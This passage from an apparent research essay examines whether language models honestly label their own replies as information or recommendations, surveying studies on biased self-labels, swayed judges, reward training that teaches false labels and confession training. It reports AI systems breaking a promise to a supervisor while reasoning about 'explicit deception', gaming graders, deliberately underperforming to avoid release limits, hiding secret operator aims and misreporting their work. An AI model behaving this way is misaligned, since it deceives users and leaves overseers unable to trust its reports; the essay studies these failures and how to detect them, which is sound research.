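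Accuracy alone could hide such a lean. Suppose readers take 100 replies as recommendations. In a fresh context, the model that wrote them labels 10 as information and 8 as instructions. In the original conversations, it labels 22 as information and 4 as instructions. Its accuracy falls from 82% to 74%, but the excess of milder labels (information) over stronger ones (instructions) rises from 2 points to 18, so the additional errors are mostly on the milder side.

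A researcher would also need to insert another model's replies as if the first model had written them. If the first model gives milder labels in the original conversation only to its own replies, self-attribution bias is the likely cause. If it gives milder labels there to all the replies, the format is probably responsible.

### Three labellers of one reply

An evaluator who wants to know what speech act a reply performed can ask the model that wrote it, either in the same conversation or in a fresh context, or ask a different model. If all three have the whole conversation and the operator's instructions, they differ as follows.

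| Labeller | What it has to go on | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The author, in the same conversation | The text, and possibly traces of the processing that produced it | Its usual misreadings, plus any bias from authorship |
| The same model, in a fresh context | The text | The same misreadings, with less bias from authorship |
| A different model | The text | Its own misreadings, many of which the author shares |

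A model's potential advantage in judging its own output is privileged access to how it produced that output, but models use this access poorly without special training. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), for example, eleven frontier models did little or no better than chance at reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answer.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared all three positions on error detection, a different task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviewers looked for the errors, and Song scored their findings with F1.

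| Reviewer | F1 | Overlap with a fresh-context review by the author's model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 27.1% | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 28.6% | 52.2% (another fresh session) |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 36.5% |

The overlap is the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that at least one found. None of these reviewers scored significantly differently from Claude in a fresh session. Starting a new session barely changed which errors Claude found, but switching to another model made more difference. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors.

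This is weak evidence about labelling. The Claude reviews came from an earlier project that did not keep its raw output, and Song treats them as unverified. The GPT-5.4 and Gemini reviewers in the table also saw the original request, which the fresh Claude sessions did not. Still, the results fit the expectation that a fresh context removes the influence of the conversation but leaves the model's blind spots.

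Using a different model doesn't remove them all either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier models chose the better of two replies, and errors by models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. Suppose two labellers are each wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors were independent, both would give the same wrong answer on 1% of replies. With a correlation of 0.42, they would do so on nearly 5%.

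*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model grading answers marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, which is especially common between models from the same provider. Using a different kind of software as the judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, an alternative to language models for such grading, tended to make mistakes in the same places as language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when several models share a consistent error, there is no contradiction between them for an evaluator to detect.

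An obvious candidate for such an error is taking an indirect speech act literally. Most of the models in the Korean study of indirect speech acts leaned towards the literal reading, so if the model that wrote a hinted recommendation labels it as information, a second model may well do the same. But Gemini and ChatGPT gave the same label to only 62% of the 50 *Among Us* utterances that Milkowski and Weninger used to choose a classifier.

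Comparing the three labels can help locate a problem. If a model repeatedly labels its reply as information in the original conversation but as a recommendation in a fresh one, the conversation is affecting its label. If both of its labels differ from another model's, the two models probably interpret the text or the definitions differently. Even if all three labels match, human readers still need to check a sample.

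The outside labellers must not see the author's label, because it could bias them. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave judges a wrong label as if it came from an earlier evaluation. On a company's classification data, this turned 10% of correct judgments into the wrong label and blocked 48% of the corrections that judges would otherwise have made. In Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), *Grounded but Not Immune*, one false note credited to an expert overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge could run code and inspect files. In most of the cases where this happened to the two Claude judges, they first reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Notes credited to an earlier AI judge had a smaller but still substantial influence.

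An evaluator can't hide a disclaimer that is part of the reply, but they can have outside labellers read the reply with and without it.

### No direct test

No published study appears to have asked models to label the speech acts in their own replies and compared their labels with outside ones. Neighbouring fields, such as research on AI tutors or on agents that declare the type of each message, might contain such a comparison under another name.

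The closest study is *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), since refusing is a speech act. The researchers asked models whether they would refuse a request, made the same request in a fresh context, and classified the reply as refusing or complying. They used 300 requests, from harmless questions to clearly dangerous ones, each in three wordings. This compares a model's own statement with an outside label, but the model is predicting its reply rather than judging one it has written. The study also covers only the distinction between refusing and complying, which is usually easy to see in the text.

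The counselling system in *PsyProbe* (2026) selects speech acts, such as an open question, and plans how to carry them out before it writes a reply. Counsellors could label the finished replies without seeing the plan. As with other labels declared in advance, comparing their labels with the selected acts would mainly measure how well the system follows its plan. To test how well the system labels its own output, a researcher would also have to show it the finished reply without the plan and ask which speech act the reply performs.

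## What happens to self-labels when they have consequences

A bank that forbids its chatbot to give investment advice might have the chatbot label every reply for the compliance department. Replies labelled "information" pass, and each one labelled "recommendation" counts as a fault. If the chatbot has just told a customer that the Alder fund would suit her best, an accurate label would record a fault that a false one would avoid. Models already describe their own habits in flattering terms, as Blandfort and Pawar found, and tend to judge their own earlier replies leniently, so a penalty could strengthen an existing bias.

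The penalty can affect the label in two ways. If the bank's fault counts are used to train the model, training can make "information" the more likely label without the model reasoning about rewards. A model may also read the rule in its prompt, or guess it, and choose the label that avoids the penalty.

### How training can teach a false label

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A common version samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the model labels the Alder reply eight times, choosing "information" five times and "recommendation" three times, and the grader gives 1 point for "information" and 0 for "recommendation". The average is 0.625. "Information" scores above the average, so training makes that label more likely, regardless of why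 the model chose either one.

A grader that could check every label would remove the problem, but some labels are easier to check than others. A model can support "I made a recommendation" by quoting the sentence, whereas it has no comparable proof that a long reply contains no recommendation. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that are lopsided in this way. In one of their tasks, a small model says whether a piece of code is correct. It can prove "buggy" by giving an input on which the code fails, but no test can prove "correct". The reward pays b for "correct" without checking it, and r for "buggy" with an input that works. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on buggy code pays pr on average, while the false answer "correct" always pays b. Honesty should therefore survive training when:

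pr / b > 1

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. The model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in most runs well below 1, but in no run above 1. Some runs just below 1 recovered, because training improved the model's honest attempts before bluffing had replaced them.

In the bank's case, suppose the label "information" earns 1 point and a checker accepts the model's quoted recommendation as proof 70% of the time. An accepted admission would then have to earn more than 1.43 points for the model to benefit from admitting a recommendation, and under the bank's rule it earns nothing. But rewarding admissions too heavily also causes errors. At a reward ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that two code models called correct fell from 80% before training to 45% for one, and from 74% to 52% for the other. A chatbot rewarded too heavily for admitting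 recommendations might start labeling plain facts as recommendations.

Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether models that had learned to bluff still represented the truth. Before training on one of the logic tasks, they fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal activity. In the ten models whose honesty later collapsed, the classifier still ranked one kind of puzzle above the other almost perfectly (AUROC 0.92–0.99), so training had changed the models' answers but left the underlying distinction in place. However, the classifier's original cutoff now put 55–98% of the relevant puzzles on the wrong side, and anyone using it to catch bluffs would need to recalibrate it. If speech act labels behave similarly, a model might still distinguish recommending from informing after training has taught it to report only informing.

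Leaving labels out of the reward doesn't guarantee that they stay accurate. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. Each run started from a version that often admitted its failures. The 20 trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, they changed only how the computer split up the calculations, which makes no mathematical difference apart from rounding, and the share of failures admitted still ranged from 19% to 85%.

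The instability also affects phrases that have nothing to do with admitting failure. "Thanks for the question" appeared in anywhere from none to 90% of replies when nothing in training determined its use, but models used it almost perfectly once the researchers tied it to a marker in the prompt. A bank that has validated self-labels on one version of a model should therefore test them again on the next, even if the new version is no worse at its main job. The effect may be weaker in other models, since smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi did not show such a large spread.

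### Telling the grader what it wants to hear

Reward-seeking is the tendency to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. It is hard to measure because a model that acts to please its grader and one that acts as its developers intend behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement-learning run and trained copies on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The honesty experiment used an early and a late version. One copy of each learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

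The models then worked on a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. A second task, in which the models could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models sided increasingly with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later models had not simply become more responsive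 to any authority in the documents.

One of the published transcripts contains something close to a speech act self-label. Before replying to the supervisor, the model planned in its reasoning to promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway, which it described as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor". The model correctly identified the act it was about to perform, but didn't tell the supervisor that it had broken the promise. If asked for a label, it might have given either the account in its reasoning or the one it gave the supervisor. The researchers picked the transcript for illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such reasoning is.

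A model like the late version might label its recommendations "information" if it believed that graders preferred that label. Nobody seems to have tested this. Researchers could use the same method, teaching one copy that graders reward "information" and developers want accurate labels, teaching another the reverse, and comparing how the two label the same replies. The existing evidence comes from one training run, before any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The released o3, or a current model, could behave differently.

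### Outside labellers can be swayed too

The bank could give the labelling to a second model, which would not be judging its own replies. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges change their verdicts when told the consequences. Three models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, classified each of 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. They judged every response four times, once with a neutral prompt and three times with a different short note added. They were told in one note that models with low scores would be retrained, in another that such models would be permanently shut down, and in the third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

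The largest change in the main results came from DeepSeek-R1 on 150 borderline, subtly harmful responses, such as an accurate description of dangerous chemical reactions without safety warnings. The model flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the note about millions of users.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that judges reliably become more lenient, because by their count 58 of 72 comparisons on two safety benchmarks showed a shift at or below zero. But a shift of zero isn't leniency. Counting the comparisons in their full results gives a weaker picture:

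| Benchmark | Fewer flagged | No change | More flagged | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

Most of the effect comes from one benchmark. The significance test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, although the three notes share a single neutral baseline. If a judge happened to flag too many responses in the baseline, it would look lenient in all three comparisons. On a third benchmark, which consists of general questions, DeepSeek-V3 flagged flawed answers 12.5 points less often with the note about millions of users, but it flagged refusals more often with each of the notes.

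It isn't clear that the consequences caused the shifts. The researchers didn't test a note of similar length that mentioned no consequences, and any note headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" might have had some effect. They had also expected the promise of wide release to make judges stricter, but on HarmBench it made them more lenient.

They also report that DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned the consequences in its reasoning across 4,560 judgments. If so, reading a judge's reasoning wouldn't reveal the bias, but the evidence is a keyword search. The keywords included "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of exactly zero may mean the search didn't work. Keyword searches can also miss a lot. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a keyword rule flagged 18.5% of reports by AI agents that had cheated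 on a task as mentioning a conflict between the instructions and the tests. Correcting for the rule's errors in a validation sample raised the estimate to about 51%.

The judges in this experiment rated text from other sources, so the results don't measure self-labels. They do suggest that an outside labeller's verdicts can depend on more than the text, and the influence doesn't always make verdicts more lenient. Brown and colleagues planted misleading notes for judges and found that on four of five sets of tasks, notes saying an agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes saying it had succeeded (53% versus 14% on one set). The bank can reduce this risk by giving the outside labeller the conversation and the definitions but not the consequences of each label.

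### Rewarding a report only for honesty

OpenAI has tried to remove the penalty for an honest self-report instead. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method for what it calls a confession, which is a report on whether the model's answer met its instructions. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the user, and graders score the answer in the usual way, for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
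2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones. For each, it judges whether the answer complied and gives its evidence. It also lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge model scores the report on how complete and accurate it is.
5. That score trains only the report and has no effect on the reward for the answer.

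A chatbot that breaks a rule can therefore keep whatever reward its answer earned and earn more by admitting what it did. The judge can still make mistakes, so the model could in principle learn to fool it with denials. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favour honest reports anyway. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick that fools the grader has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. A denial in the report might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily point to the trick it used, and the judge can easily confirm it. If the judge accepts the admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more on average than denying it.

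OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model complied, readers can't work out from this figure alone how likely it is to admit a given failure. If the model had broken its instructions 20% of the time, it would have left 22% of its failures unconfessed, compared with about 7% if it had broken them 60% of the time.

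One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of the failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This supports the argument that admissions are easier to check than answers. But the experiment had no comparison run in which the model learned the trick without confession training, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

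Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report outright that it had broken an instruction and less likely to report that it was unsure. This change could reflect greater honesty or greater thoroughness. They also found that the model more often failed to confess when it was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose.

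Results got worse on one evaluation, which tested whether models deliberately answered badly after learning that a score above 50% would prevent their release. After training, the model often reported that it had given wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. Similarly, a railway's chatbot might report that it had named the 22:40 but not that it had done so to fill an empty train.

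Reading the model's written reasoning is another way to find out what it was doing. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though in some cases confessions improved detection. Confessions did worse partly because many of the tests asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, not whether the model had done anything wrong. A confession can also miss whatever the questions don't cover, but it can be useful when there is no written reasoning to read.

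Replications have been small so far. In an informal one, training on a similar word-count task made Qwen3-8B's confessions more honest, and they stayed more honest when the prompt pressured the model to appear compliant. But when the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance, the model admitted only about 3% of its failures. An operator that tells its chatbot to call everything "information" might get similarly inaccurate labels.

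### Training a model to reveal its instructions

Simpler training can also make models more forthcoming. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret aim in its system prompt. For example, a tutoring assistant had to get a student to give their email address without revealing this aim. When asked directly whether it had hidden goals, the original model always said no, which gave it an F1 score of 0. The trained model scored 0.98, with almost no false admissions. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the secret aim, depending on the task.

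This is encouraging for cases where an operator secretly tells a chatbot to promote something. But the score measured whether the model reported what it had been told to do, not what it did, and in some tasks it achieved the secret aim less than half the time. A chatbot told to promote the emptier trains might report that aim even after a reply that only listed departures. The wording of the question also mattered. The trained model was more willing to admit that it had hidden goals than that its behaviour could cause harm, partly because some of the aims were not obviously harmful. Similarly, a model that has learned to treat "advice" as a risky word might admit to making a "suggestion" more readily than to giving "advice".

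Models can also admit too much. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since models can invent citations without special training. Still, an evaluator who counts only missed admissions would give a perfect score to a model that confesses to everything.

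Training a model to report honestly might also change how it answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter in a separate set of added weights, which is switched off while the main model writes its answer.

### What a confession could fix in a speech act label

None of this training used speech act labels, but a confession could easily include one. The system message might contain the question, "Did your reply recommend anything? If so, quote the sentence." Whether this would help depends on why the ordinary label was wrong.

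| Reason for the wrong label | Would an honesty-only reward help? |
|---|---|
| The model recognises a recommendation but calls it "information" to avoid a fault | Probably |
| It takes a hinted recommendation literally | Not unless training also improves its reading |
| It uses "instruct" in a looser sense than the evaluator | No, but a definition in the question would |
| It calls a promise one it can keep without knowing whether the system can send reminders | No, it needs a description of the system |
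| It doesn't know what influenced its reply | Probably not without training on questions with checkable answers |

Quoting the sentence should help with concealment for the same reason admitting a trick helped in the word-count task. A judge can easily recognise "The Alder fund would suit you best" as a recommendation once the model has quoted it.

Labels that people dispute are a more serious problem. The confession judge has no answer key, so it scores a label by its own reading of the reply. If it treats every imperative as an instruction, the model will learn to label "Book the seat now" as an instruction, and its confessions will appear more accurate even though they only match the judge's readings more closely. Human readers should check the judge on labels such as "recommending" and "instructing" before anyone uses it for training.

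A researcher could test whether concealment is the problem by taking replies that readers agree are recommendations and asking the model to label them under three conditions: with the bank's rule in the prompt, without it, and in a confession with the rule still in place. If the model labels them "information" only in the first condition, the penalty is probably changing its labels. If it does so in all three, it has more likely misinterpreted the replies, although training could have made the false label habitual.

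Even confessions that work could stop working if the bank used them carelessly. The bank could safely use them to find replies that need correcting. But if it counted each admitted recommendation as a fault and trained the model to reduce the count, the model could do so by making fewer recommendations or by admitting fewer of those it makes.
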